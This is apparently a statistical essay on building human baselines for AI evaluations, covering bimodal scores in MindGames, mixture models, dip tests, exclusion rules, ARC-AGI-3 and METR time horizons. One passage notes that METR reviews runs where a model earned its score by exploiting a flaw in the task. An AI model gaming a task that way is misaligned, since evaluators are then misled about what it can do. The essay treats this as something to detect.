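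They also tried this with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Training these models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset the last layers to random values and continued the training, 80 times for each mixture of data. They tested the resulting copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smallest model scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. Copies of a model three times as large did not split into two clusters at 10%.

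The cluster near zero resembles the MindGames participants who may have misread the instructions. The evidence is limited because the models were tiny by current standards and Zhao and colleagues reset only part of each Qwen model. The larger Qwen model was also more consistent, so leading models may vary less from run to run on abilities they have clearly mastered, though hardly anyone outside the companies that train those models could check this.

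Having only one training run matters less when comparing people with a released model. Everyone who uses o1-preview uses a model from the same run, so 200 well-chosen trials can describe it fairly, even if another run might have turned out differently. To claim that a training method produces models better than people, researchers should train several models and report each one's score, because each run counts as one participant.

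## Telling a real split between people from chance

The two peaks that Moore and colleagues found in MindGames may be partly due to chance, because scores based on about three games each cluster at both ends of the scale even when everyone is equally good.

With one game each, every score is 0% or 100%, whoever the players are. More games help, but slowly. If everyone wins a share *p* of their games, the chance of winning none of *m* games is (1 − *p*)ᵐ and the chance of winning all of them is *p*ᵐ. At 29%, the human average in HIDDEN, this gives:

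| Games per person | Share of people who win none | Share of people who win all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3% | under 0.001% |

If everyone in a group were equally skilled, more than a third would still score zero after three games, so many zeros are weak evidence of a real split. Perfect scores over five games are much stronger evidence, because only about one person in 490 would get one by chance.

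A plot of percentages doesn't show this difference, because someone who won their only game and someone who won all five both appear at 100%. Suppose 63 people played HIDDEN, of whom 12 played one game, 12 played two, 10 played three, 10 played four and 19 played all five. This gives an average of 3.2 games each, as in MindGames. The table compares the results to expect if everyone has a 29% chance of winning each game with those to expect if 36% of people have an 80% chance and the rest never win.

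| | Everyone equal | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 people: scores of 0% | 24 | 41 |
| All 63 people: scores of 100% | 5 | 12 |
| The 19 who played five games: no wins | 3 | 12 |
| The 19 who played five games: five wins | 0.04 | 2 |

In the equal group, about five people score 100% but only about one scores 75% or 80%. The group's plot would therefore have a large peak at the bottom and a small one at the top, even though the players don't differ. The scores of the people who played five games are far more informative than the full plot.

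### What the MindGames results can settle

Moore and colleagues report that some participants persuaded the target in all five of their games. The two conditions together had 401 games, so at most 80 people can have played five. If each had a 29% chance of winning any given game, the chance of two or more perfect scores would have been about 1%. Mixing easy and hard stories with the same average chance of winning would make perfect scores even less likely. The participants almost certainly differed in how well they played.

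That doesn't mean they formed two groups. Suppose people's success rates averaged 29% and varied smoothly, with many people near zero, fewer and fewer at higher rates, and an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3. The distribution of success rates would have no second peak, yet about one person in 22 would win all five games.

To go further, we need each participant's condition, number of games completed, number won, and order of wins and losses. The papers print only plots, and in the 2026 follow-up Moore and colleagues warn that points overlap at values such as 0, so readers can't count the zeros by eye. They have put the data and code in a public GitHub repository, which others can use to build a table of these facts.

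The number of games per person also matters. Moore and colleagues removed games in which people wrote fewer than ten characters per message, spent less than five seconds per turn or didn't finish. Someone who lost once and then stopped trying might therefore appear in the data with one game and no wins. If most of the people with no wins have only one or two counted games, their scores are weak evidence about their ability.

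### Fitting the counts

To illustrate the procedure, suppose 60 people play five games each and win 88 of the 300 games, or 29%. Of these people, 33 win no games, 5 win one, 3 win two, 5 win three, 8 win four and 6 win all five.

Researchers should plot these counts first, with a separate plot for each number of trials if people completed different numbers. Then they should compare the counts with what equal ability would produce. If everyone has the same success rate μ, the chance of *k* wins in *m* games follows the binomial formula

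$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\,\mu^k (1-\mu)^{m-k},$$

where the bracket is the number of ways to choose which *k* games are won. For μ = 0.293 and five games, it predicts 11 people with no wins, 22 with one win and hardly anyone with five. The actual counts are nothing like that.

*Overdispersion* means that counts vary more than the binomial formula allows. Here the number of wins per person has a variance of 3.58, while the formula gives 5 × 0.293 × 0.707 = 1.04. The ratio, 3.45, is an estimate of the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, so

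$$\rho = \frac{3.45 - 1}{4} = 0.61.$$

**The beta-binomial model** gives each person a success rate of their own, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. If both are above 1, the curve has a single hump in the middle. If both are below 1, it is U-shaped, with most people near 0 or near 1. The chance of *k* wins is

$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\,\frac{B(k+a,\; m-k+b)}{B(a,b)}, \qquad \mu = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1},$$

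where *B* is the beta function, which most statistics software includes. A rough fit needs only the mean and ρ. With ρ = 0.61, *a* + *b* is 1/0.61 − 1 = 0.64, so *a* is 0.29 × 0.64 = 0.19 and *b* is 0.45. A more exact method, maximum likelihood, looks for the parameters that make the observed counts most probable, and finds *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 0.49. Both are well below 1, so the fitted curve is a U.

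**The two-group model** assumes that a share π of people succeed at rate *r* and everyone else at a lower rate *u*:

$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\left[\pi\, r^k(1-r)^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,u^k(1-u)^{m-k}\right].$$

In the best fit, 36% of people are in a group that wins 75% of its games and 64% are in a group that wins 3%. The predicted share of people with no wins is 0.36 × 0.25⁵ + 0.64 × 0.97⁵ = 0.55, or 33 people out of 60.

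**The extra-zeros model** assumes that a share *z* of people can never succeed and that everyone else has the same rate *r*. It is the two-group model with *u* set to zero. For one or more wins, *P*(*k*) is 1 − *z* times the binomial formula, and for none it is

$$P(0) = z + (1-z)(1-r)^m.$$

This one can be fitted almost by hand. The 27 people who won at least once averaged 3.26 wins. Among people who can play, the average for those with at least one win should be

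$$\frac{5r}{1-(1-r)^5},$$

which equals 3.26 when *r* is 0.65. Hardly anyone with that rate would lose all five games, so about 45% of people can play and 55% can't.

| Wins out of five | People | Equal ability | Beta-binomial | Two groups | Extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 10.6 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
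| 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Parameters | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood | | −142.2 | −85.6 | −83.8 | −89.1 |
| AIC (lower is better) | | 286.4 | 175.1 | 173.5 | 182.1 |

The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed counts are under each fit. Extra parameters nearly always improve it, so the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, adds a penalty:

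$$\text{AIC} = 2 \times \text{parameters} - 2 \times \text{log-likelihood}.$$

The data rule out equal ability. The extra-zeros model also does noticeably worse than the best two, because it predicts one person with a single win when there were five, and only half the actual number of perfect scores. Replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial, so that the able players can differ in ability, would probably fix this but would add another parameter.

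The AIC values of the two-group and beta-binomial models differ by only 1.6, and analysts usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as a tie. So although these data look strongly split, we can't determine from them whether there are two distinct groups or a continuous range of ability with most people near the extremes. For many purposes this doesn't matter, since few people are near the mean in either case, but the claim that people "either get it or don't" requires two distinct groups.

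With fewer trials, the data can't answer the question. When everyone plays *m* games, the data contain only *m* independent proportions. One game each gives only the mean. Three games each give three proportions, which the two-group model can usually match exactly with its three parameters, so the data can't test the model. MindGames averages 3.2 games per person, which is close to that limit, although the people who played four or five games help.

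### Testing the same people again

A second batch of games can be more informative than a better statistical model. If everyone in the invented group were equally able, the people who won nothing in the first batch would win about 29% of the second. The other explanations make very different predictions:

| Result in the first five games | Next games won, if two groups | Next games won, if beta-binomial |
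|---|---|---|
| No wins | 3% | 3% |
| One win | 7% | 21% |
| Five wins | 75% | 91% |

The beta-binomial column is calculated as (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *m*), where *k* is the number of wins in the first *m* games. Retesting the people with one win or five wins might help distinguish between the two models, while retesting those with no wins would show only whether their zeros were bad luck. Ideally the new games would use new stories, and the comparison should allow for some improvement through practice.

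Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used repetition to test whether people's mistakes were random. Their questions were about everyday situations, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when somebody turns on the stove. Each question had two options, and people got only 71% right, which could have meant that many were guessing. The researchers then gave another 70 people some questions twice, concentrating on those they had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and a wrong answer the first time multiplied the odds of a wrong answer the second time by about 3.8, a pattern that guessing wouldn't produce. The result concerns stable mistakes on particular questions rather than a division between people, but the same design would work for MindGames.

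### Hartigan's dip test

Researchers who suspect two peaks often use Hartigan's dip test. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of people at or below each score. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip, *D*, is the largest vertical gap between the actual curve and the closest curve of that shape. Researchers then calculate how often a sample of the same size from a flat distribution would have a dip at least as large.

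The test is designed for scores that can take any value, and it is unreliable when many people share the same score. Suppose 60 equally able people play three games each and win 29% of the time. About 44% will win one game and 36% will win none. A one-peaked curve may jump only at its peak. If it jumps at one win, it can't also jump at zero, where the data jump by 36 points. At best it passes through the middle of that jump, so it misses by at least 18 points and *D* is 0.18. For 60 people, anything above roughly 0.07 counts as significant, so the test would report a split among equally able people. A comparison with the binomial formula would find nothing unusual.

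With only ten or twenty people, however, the dip test often misses two real groups unless their scores are far apart. It suits experiments with dozens of people and scores that are rarely identical, such as reaction times or averages over a hundred or more trials.

Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and language models made similar mistakes, and worried that some of their 142 online participants might be bots answering with a language model. They calculated how closely each participant's answers correlated with those of Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1, two models available when they collected the data. A group of bots should have formed a second peak at high correlations, but a dip test gave no evidence of one (dip = 0.031, p = 0.433).

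This makes a large group of bots unlikely but doesn't rule out a few. Three or four bots among 142 participants would sit in the tail of the distribution without forming a peak that the test could detect. A high p-value from a dip test therefore doesn't prove that everyone belongs to one group.

### What share of people have the ability

Sometimes the share of people who can do the task at all matters more than the number of groups. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) estimates this share, called the *prevalence*, by running a separate significance test on each participant and counting how many pass.

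Some people pass by luck. If a share γ of the population would genuinely pass and the others pass with a false positive rate α, the expected share of passes is γ + (1 − γ)α. Setting this equal to the observed share, *k* out of *n*, and solving for γ gives

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{k/n - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

In an example from Ince and colleagues, 24 of 30 people pass a test with α = 0.05, so the estimated prevalence is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.79. To express the uncertainty, they first treat every prevalence as equally likely, then update on the data. This gives a 96% probability that the prevalence is between 61% and 91%. They chose 96% partly to remind readers that such cut-offs are arbitrary.

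We can test each person in the invented group of 60 against the 10% chance baseline that Moore and colleagues used. A persuader with a 10% success rate wins at least two of five games 8% of the time, which is too often for a 5% test, but wins at least three only 0.9% of the time. The pass mark is therefore three wins. Nineteen people reach it, so the estimated prevalence is 31%, with a 96% interval of roughly 20% to 44%.

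The estimate is below the 36% from the two-group fit because some able people miss the pass mark. Ince and colleagues are careful to define prevalence as the share of people who would pass *this particular test*, which is a lower bound on the share who have the ability. The bound can be very low if each person has few trials:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 5 games (3 wins needed) | Chance of passing with 20 games (5 wins needed) |
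|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance baseline) | 0.9% | 4% |
| 20% | 6% | 37% |
| 40% | 32% | 95% |
| 75% | 90% | nearly 100% |

Someone who wins 40% of their games, four times the chance rate, would usually be classed as lacking the ability if they played only five games. Recruiting more people wouldn't correct this. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, the average estimate depended mostly on the number of trials per person and hardly at all on the number of people. More people made the estimate more precise, but adding people beyond about 50 helped less.

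The method also detects differences that a comparison of means misses. Ince and colleagues simulated two groups of 20 people with 100 trials each. In one group, everybody had a moderate effect. In the other, three quarters of people had almost no effect and the rest had a very large one. The means were so similar that a standard test found no significant difference (p = 0.78), but the estimated prevalence differed by 61 percentage points.

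The method assumes the same false positive rate for everyone, but in the real MindGames data the rate would depend on how many games each person completed. For someone who completed three games instead of five, the pass mark would be two wins and the false positive rate would be 2.8% instead of 0.9%. The simplest solution is to analyse only the people who completed all five games, though they may not be typical of all participants.

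Passing also shows only that someone does better than blind disclosure. Researchers who care about competence can set a higher threshold, such as a 50% success rate, and Ince and colleagues recommend plotting prevalence across a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, a later overview, discusses the "majority null", the hypothesis that fewer than half of people have the effect. Anyone who claims that people in general can do a task should at least be able to reject this hypothesis. The invented group, with 19 passes out of 60, is far from rejecting it. The overview adds that the units could be neural networks instead of people, so the same calculation could estimate what share of training runs acquire an ability.

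### Ten players and a gap in the middle

The human study behind ARC-AGI-3 seems to show a clearer split. ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco and published their results for the 25 public games. In one game, ka59, the ten players completed 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 levels. The mean is 3.4, but nobody completed two, three or four levels.

ARC Prize reports 458 participants, but the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports 486 and doesn't explain the difference. The 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, most of which never entered the benchmark. Testing took place three days a week so that designers could revise games quickly. Each person could try a game only once, but could restart the current level. Staff asked participants to finish after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30.

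The published scores probably contain fewer zeros than the testing sessions did, because of two exclusion rules. An attempt counted only if it lasted more than 30 actions, so anyone who gave up almost immediately left no score. The researchers also excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus. These rules may have removed many plays, since people completed about nine environments per session on average, but 2,893 attempts is only about six per person.

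The bigger problem is that ARC-AGI-3 levels come in a fixed order. A person who can't finish level 1 never gets to try level 2, so their score records only how far they got. The formulas for counts don't apply to these scores because they assume that someone who fails one task still gets a fair chance at the next, as a person who loses the first game in MindGames does.

The ka59 scores show how many people reached and completed each level:

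| Level | Reached it | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

Scores from one environment can't show that the players differed in ability, because players of identical ability could produce any set of scores on sequential levels. In the scores that ARC Prize observed, everyone who completed level 2 also completed the next three levels. This could mean that half the players understood the game and half never would. But ten players of identical ability would, on average, produce exactly the same scores if each had a 70% chance of completing level 1, a five-in-seven chance at level 2, certain success at levels 3 to 5, and chances of 80% and 75% at the last two.

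Scores would have two peaks even if all the levels were equally difficult. If everyone had an 80% chance of passing each of seven levels, 20% of players would finish with zero and 21% with seven. The scores in between would be less common, falling from 16% at one level to 5% at six. The peak at seven would include all the players who could have gone further if there were more levels.

A gap in ten scores is also easy to find if one looks at enough environments. ka59 is among the most sharply divided of the 25. Only five environments had exactly ten players, and their lists look quite different:

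| Environment | Levels | Levels completed by each of the ten players | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ar25 | 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 0 | 6.4 |
| ft09 | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3.2 |
| ka59 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3.4 |
| r11l | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 |
| vc33 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 | 5.3 |

The means for ft09 and ka59 are close, but ft09 has players at one, two and three levels.

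For the other 20 environments, ARC Prize's table lists only the ten best results, which can make a game look easier than it was. Only 15 of the 54 people who played lp85 completed all eight levels, but all ten listed players did. When one score is missing, we can sometimes work out roughly what it was. Eleven people played lf52, and the listed scores are 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1. The missing score can't be higher than 1, so eight people completed at least nine levels and three completed at most one. That gap is even wider than on ka59, and an obstacle at level 1 or 2 would explain it equally well. ARC Prize has released all 342 plays, so nobody needs to rely on the shortened lists.

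The best evidence would come from following the same people across games. If those who got stuck early on ka59 also got stuck early on other games, that would point to a lasting difference between people. If each game stopped different people, the obstacles would be specific to the games. ARC Prize's table groups scores by environment without showing which belong to the same person, so this analysis would require records that link each participant's plays.

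It would also help to know what players were thinking when they got stuck. Key presses alone are ambiguous, because someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a plan or clinging to a mistaken belief. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) asked people recruited through Prolific to think aloud while they played the same 25 games, and published 144 plays by 64 people. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Across all the plays, the researchers identified 15 firm but mistaken beliefs about how a game worked, and players later corrected 11 of them.

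So a player who seems stuck may be one discovery away from progress, which fits an obstacle better than a fixed inability. But participants first had to pass an attention check, and Liu and colleagues included only successful plays, so anyone who failed every game is missing from the data. Those people's thoughts would best explain the zeros on ka59.

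## What to do about participants who never succeed

Some participants who never win can't do the task, while others didn't understand it or didn't try. Researchers have to decide which of these people belong in the human baseline. In the invented MindGames group, where 36% of people win 80% of their games and the rest never win, dropping everyone without a win raises the baseline from 29% to 80%. A model that wins half its games would go from 21 points ahead of people to 30 points behind.

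### Why people score zero

Zeros have at least seven causes, which tend to leave different traces in the records.

| Cause of the zero | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Inability | The person passes a quiz on the rules, takes their time, tries sensible things and still fails, including on new items |
| Misunderstood instructions | The person fails the quiz or a practice trial, or pursues the wrong goal |
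| Low effort | Replies are very short, or come faster than anyone could read the screen |
| Automated respondent | Long, fluent messages appear in seconds, or the answers closely match a language model's |
| Fatigue | Messages get shorter and results get worse in later trials, whatever the order of the items |
| Test too hard | Almost everyone scores zero, including people with relevant training |
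| Bad luck | The person had only a few trials, and succeeds when tested again |

A quiz on the rules is easy to add, but it can give away part of the answer. In the HIDDEN condition of MindGames, asking participants whether the other player knows everything they know would check their understanding but also hint at what to do. A safer quiz would ask how many messages they can send and what earns the bonus. Practice trials carry the same risk, and they also give participants more experience than people who are new to the task.

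Dropping participants who score zero is a poor defence against automated respondents, because a bot may not score zero. Someone who secretly let o1-preview play for them would have won about 78% of their games in REVEALED, where the screen showed the target's mind, and would have raised the human average. Moore and colleagues instead screened people before the experiment, admitting only Prolific users who had completed between 1,000 and 10,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of at least 95%. That probably kept out many careless participants, but those who met the criteria may still have misunderstood the game.

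Records of what people did are more informative than wins and losses. In about 40% of games, people asked, at least indirectly, about everything the target knew and liked, yet they won only 29% of HIDDEN games. So in at least 11% of those games, the persuader asked the right questions and still lost. These losses suggest that people had trouble choosing what to disclose, rather than that they failed to realise the target had its own knowledge and preferences.

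The questions also show that some people in REVEALED read the extra information on their screens. If we leave out indirect questions, such as how the target would rank the proposals, people in REVEALED asked about the target's mind less often than people in HIDDEN, but they won no more often.

An eighth cause is an error in the experiment itself. GPT-4o sorted the persuader's messages, and the target ignored any disclosure or question that GPT-4o missed. In Moore and colleagues' follow-up study, one person checked 74 randomly chosen messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact and 3 of the 17 that asked about the target's mind. The target repeats each fact it registers, so an attentive persuader could notice the omission and try again, but a less attentive one could lose after choosing the right facts. The sample is small and includes messages to human targets,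 for whom the sorting made no difference, so it gives only a rough idea of how often this happened.

Moore and colleagues suggest giving the same people another test of theory of mind, such as the Strange Stories, in which people explain why characters behaved as they did. If people who never won in MindGames did well on the Strange Stories, a general lack of theory of mind probably would not explain their zeros.

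### Which exclusions are defensible

Researchers should choose their exclusion rules before they see the results, and base them on how participants behaved rather than whether they succeeded. The same rules should apply to participants who did well, so researchers should also exclude someone who ignored the instructions and won by luck.

The original MindGames rules mostly meet this standard. They removed games with very short messages or very fast turns, whatever the result. The rule against unfinished games meets it less well, because someone who is losing has more reason to leave. Researchers who use such a rule should report how many people left and how they were doing at the time.

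Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks in their experiment on questions about images, which anyone paying attention should pass. Everyone they kept had failed at most two, and 84 of the hundred online participants had passed them all. They also removed one of the 34 people in the extension with the original answer options, for clicking through without trying. These exclusions don't depend on whether the person was good at the task.

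The invented group of 124 people, with 45 good players and 79 who never win, can show how much the rule matters. Before the first game, everyone takes a quiz on the game's rules, and 30 of the 79 who never win and 5 of the 45 good players fail it.

| Rule | People left | Human baseline | Model that wins 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 124 | 29% | 21 points ahead |
| Drop everyone who failed the quiz | 89 | 36% | 14 points ahead |
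| Drop everyone without a win | 45 | 80% | 30 points behind |

The middle row is defensible if the researchers planned the quiz and report how many people failed it. The 80% in the bottom row is a fair estimate of how well the good players do, but it doesn't measure how common they are, and calling it "human performance" would be misleading.

Dropping the zeros inflates the baseline even when nobody lacks the ability. If everyone wins a share *p* of their games and plays *m* of them, the average among people with at least one win is

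$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^m}.$$

| Games per person | Baseline after dropping zeros, if everyone wins 29% | Baseline after dropping zeros, if 36% win 80% and the rest never win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 45% | 81% |
| 5 | 35% | 80% |
| 10 | 30% | 80% |

When equally able people play three games each, excluding those who never succeed makes the group look 16 points better than it is, because the people excluded were only unlucky.

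As with best performers, the remedy is to select people with one set of games and measure them with another. If everyone's true rate is 29%, those who win at least one of three qualifying games will still win about 29% of the new ones. In the two-group example, they will win about 80%. Slater and colleagues used an entry test of this kind for their game of planting beliefs. Such a baseline should always be reported with the share of people who failed to qualify, because otherwise readers can't tell whether that was one person in twenty or two in three.

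### The matching exclusion for a model

A researcher who excludes people with no wins should also exclude models with no wins. The researcher could then never report that a model can't do the task, which is a good reason to keep those people in.

Exclusion rules based on conduct are harder to apply to models. When a model writes fewer than ten characters, the cause isn't boredom, and a reply within five seconds doesn't mean it skipped the instructions. The rule for the model should serve the same purpose as the rule for people, which is to remove trials in which the participant never really took the test. These would include an empty reply caused by a lost connection and a run that stopped because the researchers' software crashed.

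Answers in the wrong format, like those of some retrained Qwen2.5 copies, are harder to classify. If researchers drop people who failed a quiz on the rules, they should also correct the model's prompt or drop its badly formatted answers. If they count those answers as failures, they should also keep the people who failed the quiz.

The rule also must not exclude participants for lacking the ability that the test is meant to measure. HIDDEN largely tests whether the persuader realises that it has to ask questions. Excluding games in which the persuader asked none, on the grounds that it must have misunderstood the game, would discard the games that showed the difference between people and models, even if the exclusion were applied to both sides.

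METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, has a fairly careful procedure for the model's side of the comparison. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first test a model on a small development set and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a separate test set. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks and check whether the model had enough room to work. They also look for runs where the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. This last check can lower a model's result, and a study that corrected only unfair failures would be biased in the model's favour.

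People deserve the same care. A participant whose browser crashed should get another attempt. Researchers should fix confusing instructions during a pilot and leave the pilot participants' results out of the study.

### What the MindGames follow-up left out

In the follow-up to MindGames, Moore and colleagues excluded many games because of the *target's* first choice of proposal, made before the conversation. They dropped a game if that choice didn't fit the target's preferences and the facts on the screen. The human targets were assigned preferences in Experiment 2 and used their own in Experiment 3.

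They had planned 200 trials per condition for Experiment 2, but so many participants dropped out that this became too expensive. They cut the target to 100 before looking at any data. They were right to decide first, because a researcher who has seen the results can stop collecting data when they look good. But they still had too few games, since only 184 of the 413 they collected were usable. In Experiment 3, they collected 422 games, dropped 52 as unfinished and another 224 because of the target's first choice, and kept 146.

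| Experiment and persuader | Finished games, HIDDEN | Kept, HIDDEN | Finished games, REVEALED | Kept, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, people | 98 | 44 | 101 | 62 |
| Experiment 2, o3 | 87 | 43 | 80 | 35 |
| Experiment 3, people | 104 | 57 | 100 | 48 |
| Experiment 3, o3 | 83 | 23 | 83 | 18 |

The rule has much in its favour. Moore and colleagues preregistered it, and targets made their first choice before reading any messages, so the persuader could not have influenced that choice. Without the rule, the persuader would have got credit for some targets who already favoured the persuader's proposal at the start.

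But it fits Experiment 2 better than Experiment 3. In Experiment 3 the researchers inferred preferences from a survey and reduced five possible answers to three: like, dislike and indifferent. A target who cared a little about one attribute and a lot about another could make a sensible choice that didn't fit these simplified preferences. The researchers would then drop the game because their model of the person was too crude.

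The rule also removed games unevenly in Experiment 3. It removed about half of the finished games with human persuaders (45% in HIDDEN and 52% in REVEALED), but about three quarters of those with o3 (72% and 78%). The persuader can't have caused this, so it probably came from differences between the targets assigned to each side. Each target could play up to five games, so a few people whose views the survey captured badly could account for many of the removed games. o3's 94% success rate in REVEALED is based on only 18 games, of which it won 17.

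Moore and colleagues repeated their tests with the dropped games put back in, leaving out only the unfinished ones. Several conclusions of Experiment 3 changed:

| Finding in Experiment 3 | p-value with the exclusions | p-value without them |
|---|---|---|
| o3 does better in REVEALED than in HIDDEN | 0.005 | 0.127 |
| Revealing the target's mind helps o3 more than it helps people | 0.043 | 0.257 |
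| o3 beats people in HIDDEN | 0.582 | 0.007 |
| o3 beats people in REVEALED | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

Moore and colleagues point out that the first two findings depend on the exclusions. The third does too, in the opposite direction, and it remains significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.028). So the data from Experiment 3 can support either "o3 and people did about equally well in HIDDEN" or "o3 did better", depending on whether the dropped games count. Only the finding that o3 beats people in REVEALED has the same direction under both rules. Moore and colleagues published both sets of results, so readers can see how the exclusions affect the findings. Any study that loses half its data should do the same.

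### Baselines built from people who finished

Some human baselines leave out failures even without an explicit exclusion rule. A median completion time, for instance, normally includes only people who completed the task, because the others have no completion time.

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline uses only the players who finished a level. In the earlier example, five of ten players finished in 20 to 60 actions, and their median of 30 became the baseline. If we count the other five as needing more than 60 actions, the median for all ten is at least 60. A model that takes 60 actions would score 25% against the first baseline and at least 100% against the second.

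Leaving out participants who never succeed makes people look faster and sets a stricter standard for the model. ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra only with people who had succeeded, so the model's lead in the number of actions is more impressive. The standard may also get stricter within a game, as weaker players drop out before the later levels.

METR's estimates of task length raise the same problem. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. To estimate the length of most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. This gives less weight to a few very long times than an ordinary average does.

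In METR's original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, or about half. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by a contributor to one of METR's task collections, objects that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress, and had an incentive to do so. Most also had to stop after about eight hours. Both practices remove long attempts and leave the quick successes.

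METR (2026) said in a January note that it excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It acknowledged that treating these failures as evidence of a longer task would increase the measured task lengths.

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, can include these attempts. Suppose six people try a task. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 4 hours. One gives up after 1 hour, another gives up after 5, and the last is still working when the eight-hour limit arrives. The geometric mean of the successful times is

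$$(2 \times 3 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2.9 \text{ hours},$$

and their median is 3 hours. To use the failures too, we count how many people are still working each time someone finishes. One of five finishes at 2 hours, one of four at 3 hours and one of three at 4 hours. The estimated share of people who would need more than 4 hours is then

$$\tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 40\%.$$

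The share falls below half at the 4-hour mark, so the estimated median is 4 hours instead of 3.

This method works when people stop for unrelated reasons, such as a dentist's appointment, because it assumes that those who leave would have needed as long as those who stay. METR's reason for leaving out failures is therefore a weak argument against survival analysis. People who leave because they are stuck are a more serious problem. They would have needed longer than average, if they could have finished at all, so even 4 hours would be too low.

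METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers other kinds of tasks, adjusts for failures by treating a task as longer when fewer people succeed at it, where success rates are available. METR's methods page for the main software tasks it used for horizons published up to May 2026 still describes averaging the successful times.

In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that taking participants' failures into account lengthens the models' time horizons by 28–47%. METR had estimated about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, so the correction would give about 6 to 7 hours. That is a large change, but it falls within METR's own 95% confidence interval for this model, which runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

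The failures had much less effect on the speed of progress. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If the reanalysis multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratios between models stay the same, and so does the doubling time. The doubling time could change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because the measured times would then fall further below a typical professional's as the tasks got harder. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

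METR's times may also be too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than professionals who do similar work every day. METR thinks its estimates probably overstate the time an expert would need. The two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

METR published newer results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Applying the 28–47% correction to these results would first require repeating the analysis on the newer data.

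Failed attempts can also be used to calculate a human success rate, which then serves as the baseline. METR's time horizon uses a fixed success rate, usually 50% or 80%, for tasks of every length. If only 40% of skilled people complete a certain eight-hour task, a model that completes it 45% of the time has outperformed them but still misses the 50% threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares models with the success rates that people achieved. METR has given these rates little weight because people had weak incentives to finish long tasks, but the post argues that imperfect human data is still a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed percentage. That is probably right for claims about people working under METR's conditions, though motivated employees might succeed much more often.

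### Whether the zeros should stay

One reason to keep the zeros is that people who fail are part of the population. Real customers and employees misread instructions, lose interest and get tired, and a model that doesn't may be more useful for that reason. But some zeros, such as those of people who skimmed the rules, may be worth removing because they reflect how the experiment was run rather than what the participants could do.

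| Claim | Treatment of the zeros |
|---|---|
| A random person from this pool would succeed this often under these conditions | Keep everyone who took the test |
| People who understand the task succeed this often | Drop those who fail a planned check of the rules, and report how many |
| Competent people succeed this often | Select people with one set of items and measure them with another |
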